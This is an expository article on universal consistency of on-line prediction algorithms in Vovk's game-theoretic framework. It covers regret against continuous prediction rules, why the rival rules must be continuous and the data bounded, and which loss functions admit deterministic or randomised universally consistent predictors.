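# Universal consistency of on-line prediction algorithms: what it guarantees and how it is obtained from forecasting

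## What does it mean for an on-line predictor to be universally consistent?

An on-line prediction algorithm predicts outcomes one at a time and receives each true outcome before predicting the next. It is universally consistent if, in the long run, its average loss is no worse than that of any fixed continuous rule for turning data into predictions. This guarantee assumes no probability model, so it holds whether the data come from the weather or from an opponent who watches the algorithm and tries to make it fail. The notion belongs to a branch of learning theory called competitive on-line prediction or universal prediction of individual sequences.

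### The prediction game

Take an electricity company. Every evening it has a weather report, it settles on a figure for tomorrow's demand, and a day later it reads off what the demand was. Vladimir Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006), treats problems of this kind as a game between two players, Predictor and Reality. Each round $n = 1, 2, \ldots$ has three moves:

1. Reality announces a datum $x_n$ from a data space $\mathbf{X}$.
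2. Predictor announces a prediction $\gamma_n$ from a prediction space $\Gamma$.
3. Reality announces an outcome $y_n$ from an outcome space $\mathbf{Y}$.

Both players see all earlier moves, so Reality may choose the outcome after seeing the prediction. Whoever sets up the problem largely decides what the datum contains. For a time series it might be the last few outcomes, and for recognising handwritten digits it would be a description of the image.

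A loss function $\lambda(x, \gamma, y)$ measures how bad the prediction $\gamma$ is when the datum is $x$ and the outcome is $y$. The most common example is the square loss, $(y - \gamma)^2$. Predictor's total loss over $N$ rounds is the sum of the losses in each round.

Predictor may use the whole history of the game. Its rivals are much simpler. A prediction rule is a fixed function $D$ from data to predictions: on datum $x_n$ it predicts $D(x_n)$, and it never learns anything. Write $L_N$ for Predictor's total loss over $N$ rounds, and

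$$L_N(D) = \lambda(x_1, D(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \lambda(x_N, D(x_N), y_N)$$

for the total loss of $D$ on the same sequence. The regret of Predictor against $D$ is the difference between the two,

$$R_N(D) = L_N - L_N(D),$$

and dividing by $N$ gives the average regret.

Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) motivates subtracting a rival's loss from the predictor's with the case where outcomes are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Someone who knew the distribution would minimize expected square loss by predicting its mean every time, with an expected loss of $\sigma^2$ per round. A fair score for a predictor that does not know the distribution is therefore its expected loss minus $\sigma^2$, the expected loss of the best constant prediction. The same subtraction makes sense for any sequence of outcomes, even without a distribution. Orabona traces the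 idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, who disliked the word "regret" as too "charged with emotion". James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

### Some mathematical vocabulary

A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its points, such as the line, the plane or Euclidean space of any higher dimension. A set in a metric space is compact if every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. In Euclidean space the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. For example, the interval $[0,1]$ is compact, but the whole line is not, because the sequence $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ has no convergent subsequence. The interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints is not compact either, because $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \ldots$ converges to 0, which is not in the set. A set is precompact if adding its limit points makes it compact. In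 Euclidean space the precompact sets are the bounded ones.

A function is continuous if, for every $x$, its values at points close to $x$ are close to its value at $x$. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Square loss is convex in the prediction, so the loss of the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses.

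The last term to define is the upper limit, written $\limsup$. A sequence has an upper limit of at most zero if, for every positive $\epsilon$, the sequence eventually stays below $\epsilon$. The sequence need not converge. For example, $-1, 0, -1, 0, \ldots$ has no limit, but its upper limit is zero.

### The definition

Fix the spaces and the loss function. An on-line prediction algorithm is universally consistent if, for every continuous prediction rule $D: \mathbf{X} \to \Gamma$ and every way Reality may play,

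$$\{x_1, x_2, \ldots\} \text{ and } \{y_1, y_2, \ldots\} \text{ precompact} \;\Longrightarrow\; \limsup_{N \to \infty} \frac{R_N(D)}{N} \le 0.$$

Vovk's *Metric entropy in competitive on-line prediction* proves in a few lines that algorithms with this property exist for square loss when the data come from a compact metric space and the outcomes from a known interval. The formula is also short, but most of its meaning depends on the order of its parts.

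The definition does not involve probability. The inequality must hold on every sequence that meets the condition on the left, including sequences that Reality chooses move by move in response to the predictions. A guarantee that held only with probability one would be weaker, because it could fail on a set of sequences with probability zero.

The algorithm is chosen before the rule $D$, and the same algorithm must work for all continuous rules. But $D$ is fixed before $N$ goes to infinity. For each $D$ and each tolerance $\epsilon$, the average regret stays below $\epsilon$ after some round, which can be very late for a complicated rule. No single round works for all continuous rules. For example, let $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ be distinct points on a line, and stop the game after $N$ rounds. Connecting the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N)$ with line segments gives a continuous rule with zero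 square loss so far, and no predictor can be expected to match a rule drawn after the outcomes are known. The definition removes this advantage by keeping the rule unchanged in rounds $N+1$, $N+2$ and so on. Universal consistency therefore guarantees nothing about any finite number of rounds, and Vovk calls it only a minimal requirement for successful prediction.

The condition on the left means, in Euclidean space, that the data and the outcomes stay bounded. Predictor may assume this but does not know the bounds. This is only a mild handicap. Suppose we have, for every finite box, an algorithm that works as long as the data and outcomes stay inside the box. Predictor starts with the algorithm for the box of side 2. Whenever a point lands outside the current box, Predictor switches to the algorithm for a box at least twice as large that contains the new point. If the sequence is bounded,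 there are only finitely many switches. The excess loss from before the last switch is then a fixed number, so its contribution to the average loss tends to zero as $N$ grows. If the switches never end, the sequence is unbounded and the guarantee does not apply. Vovk uses a version of this argument for more general spaces.

The inequality is one-sided, so Predictor may do better than every fixed rule, and a good algorithm often will when the relation between datum and outcome drifts.

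Both total losses in the formula are computed on the sequence that actually occurred, which Predictor's moves may have influenced. If predictions do not affect later outcomes, as in rainfall forecasting, $R_N(D)$ measures how much Predictor would have reduced its loss by following $D$ from the start. Vovk, in *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*, calls a decision maker without such influence "small" and points out that smallness is needed to interpret the result but not to prove it.

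### A worked example

Let the outcome be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let the datum be the morning's cloud cover, which alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. It rains on exactly the days when the cloud cover is 0.8. We compare two prediction rules under square loss. One always predicts $1/2$, and the other predicts the cloud cover itself, $D(x) = x$.

We compare them with two simple predictors. The running average first predicts 0.5, then the mean of all past outcomes. The split average predicts the mean of the past outcomes that came with the same value of the datum, or 0.5 when the value is new.

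| Round | Datum | Outcome | Running average: prediction | Loss | Split average: prediction | Loss | Loss of rule $1/2$ | Loss of rule $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
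| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.426 | | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

After six rounds, the running average has an average regret of $0.426 - 0.25 = 0.176$ against the constant rule and $0.386$ against the rule $x$. The split average has average regrets of $-0.167$ and $0.043$ against the same two rules.

We can't determine an upper limit from six rounds, so suppose the pattern continues forever. The running average's predictions approach $1/2$ and its loss per round approaches $0.25$. Its average regret goes to zero against the constant rule, but to $0.25 - 0.04 = 0.21$ against the rule $x$. This one sequence and one continuous rule are enough to show that the running average is not universally consistent.

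The split average makes no further errors on this sequence, so its total loss stays at 0.5, and from round 13 on it is ahead of the rule $x$ as well. But it is not universally consistent either. If the cloud cover varies slightly, so that no value ever occurs twice, the split average always predicts 0.5, while the rule $x$ continues to do well. This is because the split average has no way to use what happened at 0.80 to predict for a morning at 0.81.

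A universally consistent algorithm has to do better than both. The continuous rule $D(x) = (x - 0.2)/0.6$ predicts 1 at 0.8 and 0 at 0.2, so its loss on the original sequence is zero. Any universally consistent algorithm must therefore have an average loss that converges to zero on that sequence, even though it is not given the relationship between clouds and rain in advance.

### How it differs from low loss, expert advice and constant rivals

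It would be natural to conclude that a universally consistent predictor predicts well. It does so only where some continuous rule predicts well. Let the outcomes be flips of a fair coin, unrelated to the data. If the probability of a 1 is $p$, the expected square loss of a prediction $\gamma$ is

$$p(1-\gamma)^2 + (1-p)\gamma^2 = p(1-p) + (\gamma - p)^2,$$

an identity that appears in Vovk's treatment of square loss. For a fair coin this is $1/4 + (\gamma - 1/2)^2$, which is never below $1/4$. Every rule therefore averages at least $1/4$ in the long run (with probability one), and so does every predictor. Someone who says $1/2$ each time has an average regret with an upper limit of at most zero against all of them, and has learned nothing, because there was nothing to learn.

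No algorithm can guarantee low loss in absolute terms. Reality moves last, and can always announce 0 when the prediction is at least $1/2$ and 1 when it is less, so that Predictor loses at least $1/4$ on every round. If Reality plays this way against a universally consistent algorithm, however, the resulting sequence is one that no continuous rule predicts well either. The algorithm's average loss is at least $1/4$, and its average regret against each continuous rule has an upper limit of at most zero, so each rule's average loss has a lower limit of at least $1/4$.

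Much of on-line learning theory concerns prediction with expert advice, where Predictor receives recommendations from a list of experts and tries to do about as well as the best of them. A universally consistent algorithm competes with every continuous prediction rule, and therefore with any finite list of them. Competing with a finite list does not imply universal consistency, because the continuous functions on an interval form an infinite-dimensional family, and an algorithm that competes with a thousand of them may do much worse than another. However, experts in that literature can usually base their recommendations on anything, whereas a prediction rule depends only on $x_n$. A guarantee against a list of experts can therefore cover strategies that universal consistency does not, such as one that switches rules halfway through the game.

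Universal consistency is most likely to be confused with competing against the best constant prediction, which game theorists call by the same name. Orabona proves that for outcomes between 0 and 1, the running average of past outcomes has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln N$ against the best constant after $N$ rounds, whatever the sequence. That is about 0.03 per round after a thousand rounds. The proof imagines a guesser who can include the current outcome in the mean before guessing it. A lemma of Hannan's shows that this guesser's total loss is no greater than the best constant's. The running average leaves out the current outcome, which can move the mean by at most $1/n$ on round $n$. The extra loss is therefore at most a multiple of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots + 1/N$, a sum that grows like the logarithm of $N$.

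Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, call a strategy universally consistent if it does as well as the best constant action. They acknowledge that this standard is weak. In their example, a player guesses the side of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The best constant guess is right half the time, so a player who is right half the time meets the standard. They therefore sort the rounds into categories, for instance by the previous outcome, and aim to do as well as the best constant action within each category. They show that this is possible as long as the number of categories in use grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The split average in the table applies the same idea, with two values of cloud cover as the categories.

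Competing with continuous functions of the datum is a stronger requirement of the same kind. A continuous real-valued rule on a compact set is nearly constant on each cell of a fine enough partition, so doing well against all continuous rules amounts to doing well against constants on ever finer cells. If the data space has only one point, every rule is a constant and the two meanings of "universal consistency" coincide.

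### Where the notion came from

The term "universal consistency" comes from statistics. In 1977 Charles Stone showed that there are prediction methods whose expected loss approaches the best possible for every distribution of the data, provided the examples are drawn independently from that distribution. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi recall in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* that the result "stunned the nonparametric community", meaning statisticians who don't assume a particular form for the distribution.

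Competitive on-line learning developed separately, and in November 2005 Vovk remarked with some surprise, in *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, that the field did not seem to have even a definition of universal consistency. He gave one for square loss, with a known bound on the outcomes, and proved that algorithms satisfying it exist when the data are points in a Euclidean space. The version with a general loss function and unknown bounds followed in 2006.

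Earlier algorithms by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, and later by Peter Auer and colleagues, competed with large families of functions, but only with functions whose complexity stayed below a cap chosen in advance. A fixed cap rules out universal consistency, since some continuous rules can only be approximated by functions above it. Auer and colleagues noticed that one could avoid this problem by running the algorithm with many different caps and merging the predictions, but they did not develop the idea. Vovk credits them with the observation and regards his own contribution as the first explicit statement that universally consistent on-line algorithms exist.

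Later papers also use the name for settings between the two. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022), for example, concerns predictors that learn on-line from data produced by a random process. Vovk's definition involves no random process, but it requires the rival rules to be continuous and the data and outcomes to stay within a compact set. Stone needed neither restriction.

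## Why must the rival rules be continuous and the data stay bounded?

Stone didn't have to require continuous rules or bounded data because his data were random, whereas in Vovk's game Reality chooses the data. If the definition dropped either requirement, Reality would have a simple strategy that makes every predictor do much worse than some fixed rule.

### A threshold that no predictor can find

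Let the data, the predictions and the outcomes all lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the loss be the absolute loss $|y - \gamma|$, the distance between outcome and prediction. Write $\operatorname{sign}\gamma$ for $1$ if $\gamma \ge 0$ and for $-1$ otherwise. Vovk lets Reality play

$$x_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\operatorname{sign}\gamma_i}{3^i}, \qquad y_n = -\operatorname{sign}\gamma_n.$$

The outcome is always the endpoint of the interval farthest from the prediction, so Predictor's loss on every round is $1 + |\gamma_n|$, which is at least 1. The datum starts at 0. After round $n$, it increases by $1/3^n$ if the prediction was zero or more and decreases by the same amount otherwise.

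Suppose Predictor starts with 0 and then uses the nearest-neighbour method, which repeats the outcome that came with the closest earlier datum. The first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Datum | Prediction | Outcome | Predictor's loss | Threshold rule's prediction | Threshold rule's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
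| 4 | 7/27 ≈ 0.259 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The data converge to $1/3 - 1/9 + 1/27 - \cdots = 1/4$, alternating between values above and below it. The outcome is $-1$ when the datum is below $1/4$ and $1$ when it is above. The threshold rule in the table predicts $-1$ below $1/4$ and $1$ at or above it, so its loss is always zero.

The same thing happens to any other predictor, though usually with a different threshold. Let $c = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{sign}\gamma_i/3^i$ be the point to which the data converge, and let $D(x)$ be $-1$ for $x < c$ and $1$ for $x \ge c$. The move after round $n$ has length $1/3^n$, and all later moves together cover at most half that distance, so they can't undo it. If $\gamma_n \ge 0$, the datum moves right and $c$ lies to the right of $x_n$, which gives $D(x_n) = -1 = y_n$. If $\gamma_n < 0$, then $c$ lies to the left and $D(x_n) = 1 = y_n$. The rule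 $D$ has zero loss, and Predictor's average regret against it is at least 1 forever. (Powers of 2 would not do. The later moves could then cancel an earlier one exactly, and $c$ could fall on one of the data.)

The rule stays the same throughout the game, unlike one drawn through the points once the outcomes are known. If Predictor's algorithm is deterministic, anyone who has it can work out both players' moves, and so $c$ to any accuracy, before the first round. Each such algorithm therefore has a fixed rule against which it fails.

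Continuous rules also predict badly on the sequence in the table. Since $x_n$ converges to $c$, a continuous rule's predictions converge to its value at $c$, so in the long run the rule does no better than a constant. Every constant has an average loss of 1 because the outcomes alternate between $-1$ and $1$.

### Which families of rules are vulnerable

Thresholds are a special case of a general result. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) consider rules that predict 0 or 1, and an adversary who must keep the outcomes consistent with some rule in a given family. A Littlestone tree for the family is a binary tree with a datum at each node and two branches below it, for the outcomes 0 and 1, such that every finite path down the tree agrees with some rule in the family. If the family has a Littlestone tree of infinite depth, the adversary can make Predictor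 wrong every time. The adversary shows the datum at the top, announces whichever outcome Predictor did not predict, follows that branch to the next datum, and repeats this forever. If the family has no such tree, Bousquet and colleagues prove that some predictor makes only finitely many errors against any adversary.

Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, and Vovk's data are a path through one, with 0 at the top, $\pm 1/3$ below it, and so on. Thresholds on the natural numbers have no such tree, and Predictor can learn them with finitely many errors. Predictor predicts 0 until some datum $k$ has the outcome 1. The threshold is then at most $k$, which leaves finitely many candidates. If Predictor always follows one of the remaining candidates, each further error rules out at least one. The number of errors cannot be bounded in advance, because $k$ can be arbitrarily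 large. A threshold on the natural numbers is also a continuous function, since different data are at least 1 apart.

Thresholds on the line can still be learned by an algorithm designed for the process that generates the data. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, replace the adversary with a random process and show that for each such process, some algorithm learns every threshold, meaning that its share of errors goes to zero. But no single algorithm does this for all processes. Given any algorithm, they generate the data by walking down the infinite tree at random, so that a coin toss settles each outcome and the algorithm errs about half the time whatever it predicts. The difficulty comes from requiring one algorithm to handle every way of producing the data, as universal consistency does.

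A universally consistent predictor can still match a threshold rule when the data rarely come close to the threshold $c$. A steep continuous ramp between $c - \delta$ and $c$ can replace the jump at $c$. The two rules differ only on that interval, so their average absolute losses differ by at most twice the share of rounds whose data fall there. Predictor does as well as the ramp in the long run, however steep it is. If the share of rounds on the ramp goes to zero with $\delta$, Predictor also does as well as the threshold rule. Vovk's strategy for Reality prevents this by placing all late data near $c$. Independent draws from one distribution do not concentrate around a jump like this, so the rival rules need not be continuous when the data are random. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to illustrate this gap between random and worst-case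 data.

### Data that run off to infinity

Now let all the rivals be continuous, but let the data go wherever Reality likes on the real line. Reality can simply announce $x_n = n$. For each $n$, take the tent-shaped function

$$\phi_n(x) = \max(0,\; 1 - 2|x - n|),$$

which is 1 at $n$ and falls to 0 at a distance of one half on either side. No two tents overlap. For any outcomes $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ at all, the function

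$$D(x) = \phi_1(x)\,y_1 + \phi_2(x)\,y_2 + \cdots$$

is continuous, because near any point at most two of its terms are nonzero, and $D(n) = y_n$ for every $n$. If the outcomes begin $1, -1, -1$, for example, the rule rises to 1 at $x = 1$, drops to $-1$ at $x = 2$, returns to 0 at $x = 2.5$ and drops to $-1$ again at $x = 3$. Reality can answer each prediction with $y_n = -\operatorname{sign}\gamma_n$ as before. Predictor loses at least 1 per round and $D$ loses nothing.

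Vovk makes this argument for any metric space in which the data need not stay in a compact set. It rules out competing with all continuous rules "unless the loss function satisfies some very special properties", for instance if one prediction is best whatever the outcome. The problem can arise even when the data are bounded numbers. If the data space is the open interval from 0 to 1, Reality can play $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \ldots$ and the rule can use ever narrower tents. The rule oscillates faster and faster towards 0, but it is continuous on the whole data space because 0 is not in that space. This is why the definition requires a compact closure within the data space, not just bounded numbers.

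The outcomes need a bound as well, at least for square loss. Leave out the data, and let predictions and outcomes be any real numbers. In round $n$ Reality announces $-10^n$ if the prediction is zero or more, and $10^n$ if it is negative. In the first case the constant rule $-1$ is at least one unit closer to the outcome than Predictor, so its loss is smaller by at least

$$10^{2n} - (10^n - 1)^2 = 2 \cdot 10^n - 1.$$

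This advantage far exceeds the total that the constant rule can have lost relative to Predictor in all earlier rounds. The constant rule $1$ has the same advantage when the prediction is negative. One of the two cases occurs infinitely often, and Predictor's average regret against the corresponding constant rule has no upper bound. This particular argument does not work for absolute loss, because moving a prediction by one unit changes the absolute loss by at most one, however far away the outcome is.

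Continuity and boundedness help Predictor only in combination. At most 100 points of the interval $[0,1]$ can all be more than $0.01$ apart, so if the data stay in that interval, all but at most 100 of them fall within $0.01$ of an earlier one. On a compact set, a continuous rule gives nearly equal predictions at any two points that are close enough. So for any given rule and any desired accuracy, Predictor lacks relevant experience in only finitely many rounds. In the threshold example, Predictor has plenty of earlier data nearby, but they don't help it predict the next outcome. In the example with tents, there are no earlier data nearby.

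When discontinuous rivals are allowed, a similar condition replaces boundedness. Hanneke and Wang give it for the class of all measurable rules, which includes practically any rule one could write down. However the data space is split into countably many pieces, the number of pieces that the data fall in during $N$ rounds must become a negligible fraction of $N$ as $N$ grows. If losses are unbounded, the data may fall in only finitely many pieces. The proof in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) resembles the one with tents: a rule can take an arbitrary value on each piece, so earlier data do not help with the first prediction there.

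### When the datum is the whole history

It seems fairer to let the rival rules see the history too, by setting

$$x_n = (y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}).$$

The data space is then the set of all finite sequences of outcomes. It consists of separate pieces, one for each length, because no sequence of one length is close to a sequence of another. A function on this space is continuous if it is continuous on each piece. A rule with the constant value $y_n$ on the sequences of length $n-1$ is therefore continuous, and it predicts every outcome perfectly because the game uses each piece exactly once. The pieces serve the same purpose as the tents, even if all the outcomes are 0 or 1.

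Vovk concludes that the data space has to be a bottleneck, so someone has to compress the history into a datum that leaves the rules less freedom, such as the last ten outcomes. If the outcomes lie in $[0,1]$, these data stay in a ten-dimensional cube, which is compact, so the guarantee applies to every continuous rule based on the last ten outcomes.

Vovk's theorems require the data space to be locally compact, which means that every point has a compact neighbourhood. Euclidean spaces have this property, but most infinite-dimensional spaces do not. The requirement lets Predictor extend the method of switching to ever larger boxes to a general space, using sets from a game between two players, Remover and Evader. In each round Remover names a compact set and Evader names a point outside it. Evader wins if the points he names form a precompact set. Gary Gruenhage proved that Remover has a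 winning strategy in every locally compact metric space, and Predictor uses Remover's sets in place of the boxes.

The switching method fails if the data space is not locally compact. Let $p$ be a point with no compact neighbourhood. Remover's compact set in round $n$ cannot contain the whole ball of radius $1/n$ around $p$, so Evader can choose a point in the ball that is outside the set. These points converge to $p$, so they form a precompact set and Evader wins. This does not rule out other methods, and Vovk leaves open whether a weaker condition on the data space would be enough.

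Local compactness alone doesn't solve the problem with histories. If the outcomes lie in $[0,1]$, the sequences of any one length form a compact set, so the space of all finite histories is locally compact and Vovk's existence theorem covers it. But the history grows longer every round, so it never stays in a compact set. The guarantee then holds trivially, because no sequence of play meets its condition. Vovk acknowledges that his definition may formalise the goal poorly when large parts of the data space cannot be expected to be compact.

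The rival rules can be allowed to use the entire past. In *Competing with stationary prediction strategies*, Vovk writes every history as a sequence that stretches back forever, with a placeholder for the rounds before the game began. If the individual data and outcomes come from compact spaces, these sequences all belong to one compact space, in which two histories are close when their recent entries are close. A continuous rule on this space may look at the whole past, but the distant past can have only a small effect on its prediction. "Predict the opposite of the last outcome" is one such rule. Vovk proves that, for convex losses, one algorithm can compete with all of these rules.

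### Are discontinuous rules computable?

The threshold example shows that the class of rivals needs some restriction, but not that continuity is a natural one. Vovk argues for continuity on the grounds that Predictor need only consider rules that someone could compute, and that computable rules are often held to be continuous. He traces this view to the "continuity principle" of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

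The reasoning is that a computer can't read a real number all at once, only better and better approximations to it, and must produce its answer, to any required accuracy, after finitely many of them. Any other number that fits the same approximations gets the same answer to that accuracy, so nearby data get nearby predictions. The threshold rule can't be computed this way at its threshold, because if the datum is exactly $1/4$, a computer can't determine from finitely many approximations whether it is slightly below $1/4$.

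Reality's strategy exploits this weakness. In the nearest-neighbour game above, the distance between $x_n$ and the threshold is $\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 3^{-(n-1)}$. By round 100, a user of the threshold rule would need to measure the datum to about 48 decimal places to know which side it is on. Vovk's *Competing with Markov prediction strategies* proves that Predictor can also compete with discontinuous rules if the rivals see the data only to some finite precision.

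The objection is that continuity follows from one particular definition of computing with real numbers. In the paper on stationary strategies, Vovk himself notes that influential modern definitions do not require computable functions to be continuous, and cites work by Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale, later joined by Felipe Cucker. Their idealised machine stores real numbers exactly and compares two of them in a single step, so a program that applies a threshold at $1/4$ is about as simple as a program can be.

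Which definition is appropriate depends on where the data come from. For measured quantities such as temperature or demand, the older view seems closer to the facts, since nobody measures them to 48 decimal places. For data that are exact by nature, such as whole numbers, every rule is continuous, so the two definitions don't disagree about continuity. The case for continuity is therefore reasonable in most applications, but it rests on a view about measurement and computation that the mathematics does not require. That view also supports only half of the definition. It gives a reason to leave out discontinuous rules, but a universally consistent predictor also competes with continuous rules that no program can compute. There are many such rules, because there are uncountably many continuous functions and only countably many programs.

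## Which loss functions allow a deterministic predictor, and when must it randomise?

Even against continuous rivals and with bounded data, Predictor can fail for some loss functions. The most important property is convexity in the prediction. If the loss is convex, Predictor can guard against two possible outcomes by predicting something in between. Otherwise, the intermediate prediction may incur a greater loss than the average for the two extreme predictions, and Predictor may have to choose between the extremes at random.

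### Two existence theorems

Vovk proves one theorem for predictors that do not randomise and one for predictors that do. In both, the data space and the outcome space are locally compact metric spaces, and the loss function is continuous and compact-type. A loss is compact-type if, for every compact set $A$ of data, every compact set $B$ of outcomes and every number $M$, there is a compact set $C$ of predictions such that

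$$\lambda(x, \gamma, y) > M \quad \text{for all } x \in A,\; y \in B \text{ and } \gamma \notin C.$$

In other words, predictions that are far enough away are bad for all data in $A$ and all outcomes in $B$ at once. Under these assumptions:

- If the prediction space is a convex subset of a Fréchet space and the loss is convex in the prediction, there is a universally consistent deterministic algorithm.
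- If the prediction space is any metric space, there is a universally consistent randomised algorithm, whether or not the loss is convex.

A randomised algorithm announces a probability distribution over predictions in each round and draws its actual prediction from that distribution.

A Fréchet space is a vector space with a distance that stays the same when two points are shifted by the same vector. Every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another must converge to a point of the space, and every ball around zero must contain a convex neighbourhood of zero. Euclidean spaces and many spaces of functions are Fréchet spaces, so a prediction can be a whole curve. For example, it can be chosen from the set of all curves on an interval whose height and slope stay within given bounds. This set is convex and compact.

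The compact-type condition allows Predictor to ignore competing rules that make remote predictions. Under square loss with outcomes between $-b$ and $b$, a rule that predicts more than $b$ would always do better by predicting $b$. For a general compact-type loss, Vovk replaces a rule's remote predictions with a fixed default prediction and blends the two for intermediate predictions, so that the new rule stays continuous and never has a greater loss. Predictor then only has to compete with rules whose predictions stay in one compact set. The Fréchet condition ensures that this set can also be convex, so averages of predictions stay inside it.

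### Which common losses qualify

For square loss on the real line, with outcomes between $-b$ and $b$, every prediction more than $b + \sqrt{M}$ away from zero has loss greater than $M$, so $C$ can be the interval from $-b-\sqrt{M}$ to $b+\sqrt{M}$. For absolute loss, the same argument works with $M$ in place of $\sqrt{M}$. If the prediction space is compact, every loss is compact-type, because $C$ can be the whole space.

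| Loss | Predictions | Outcomes | Convex | Compact-type | Theorem that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, $(y-\gamma)^2$ | real line | real line | yes | yes | both |
| Absolute, $\lvert y-\gamma\rvert$ | real line | real line | yes | yes | both |
| 0/1: 1 for an error, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | no | yes | randomised |
| Square root, $\sqrt{\lvert y-\gamma\rvert}$ | $[0,1]$ | 0 or 1 | no | yes | randomised |
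| Capped square, $\min(1, (y-\gamma)^2)$ | real line | $[0,1]$ | no | no | neither |
| Logarithmic: $-\ln\gamma$ if $y=1$, $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ if $y=0$ | between 0 and 1, endpoints excluded | 0 or 1 | yes | no | neither |

For 0/1 loss, convexity fails because the prediction space itself is not convex: it contains 0 and 1 but nothing in between.

Capped square loss is not compact-type because a prediction of one million has a loss of only 1. Logarithmic loss is not compact-type either, because a prediction close to 0 has a large loss if the outcome is 1 but a small loss if the outcome is 0, and the definition requires the loss to be large for both.

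A loss function can also fail to be compact-type because of the data. For example, the loss $x(y-\gamma)^2$ weights each round by a number $x$ between 0 and 1. When $x = 0$, every prediction has zero loss, so the loss function is not compact-type. If the data space excludes the weight 0, the loss function is compact-type, because every compact set of weights is then bounded away from 0.

In the paper on stationary strategies, Vovk handles bounded losses by adding points at infinity to the spaces. For the capped square loss, it is enough to add one prediction, "infinity", whose loss is 1 whatever the outcome. This makes the prediction space compact and keeps the loss continuous, so the randomised theorem applies. Predictor never has to announce infinity, because predicting 3 also gives a loss of 1 for every outcome between 0 and 1.

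### When a compromise costs too much

The deterministic theorem needs convexity, as the example of 0/1 loss without any data shows. The only deterministic rules are "always 0" and "always 1". Reality waits for the prediction and announces the other bit, so Predictor loses 1 on every round. Exactly one of the two rules errs in each round, so their losses over $N$ rounds sum to $N$, and the better one loses at most $N/2$. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, attributes this example to Thomas Cover.

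The better constant rule may change as the game goes on, but at least one of the two loses at most $N/2$ for infinitely many $N$, and Predictor's average regret against that rule has an upper limit of at least $1/2$. So no deterministic algorithm is universally consistent for 0/1 loss, even when it is compared only with two constant rules.

Allowing predictions between 0 and 1 does not always help. Suppose the outcomes are still 0 and 1, Predictor can choose any number in $[0,1]$, and the loss is $\sqrt{|y - \gamma|}$. Reality again announces the outcome farther from the prediction. That outcome is at least $1/2$ away, so Predictor loses at least $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707$ per round. In each round, one of the constant predictions 0 and 1 loses 1 and the other loses 0, so their average loss is $1/2$. Predictor's average regret against at least one of them therefore has an upper limit of at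 least 0.207.

The same strategy for Reality is harmless under absolute or square loss. Predictor can answer $1/2$ every time, and its loss is then $1/2$ per round under absolute loss and $1/4$ under square loss. The losses of the constant predictions 0 and 1 again average $1/2$ per round. When a loss function is convex, the loss at $1/2$ is never greater than the average of the losses at 0 and 1, but the square root loss does not have this property.

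### A geometric test

*The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability* (Kalnishkan and Vyugin, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition when there are finitely many outcomes, assuming a compact prediction space and a continuous loss that may be infinite at some points.

With two outcomes, each prediction corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are its losses when the outcome is 0 and when it is 1. Kalnishkan and Vyugin call a point a superprediction if it is at least as large in both coordinates as the point of some prediction.

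For absolute loss, the predictions give the points $(\gamma, 1-\gamma)$, which form a straight segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. For square loss, they form a curve between the same endpoints that bends towards the origin. The set of superpredictions is convex in both cases. For square root loss, the points $(\sqrt{\gamma}, \sqrt{1-\gamma})$ form a quarter of the unit circle, which bends away from the origin. The set is not convex because the segment between the endpoints lies outside it. For 0/1 loss, the predictions give only the two endpoints, and the set has an L-shaped edge with its corner at $(1,1)$.

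Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove that a deterministic predictor can make its regret against any finite list of experts grow more slowly than $N$ if and only if the finite part of this set is convex. If it is not convex, there are two constant predictions and a positive number $\theta$ such that Reality can make the larger of the predictor's regrets against them at least $\theta N$ for every $N$. Constant rules are continuous, so in this case a deterministic predictor cannot be universally consistent either.

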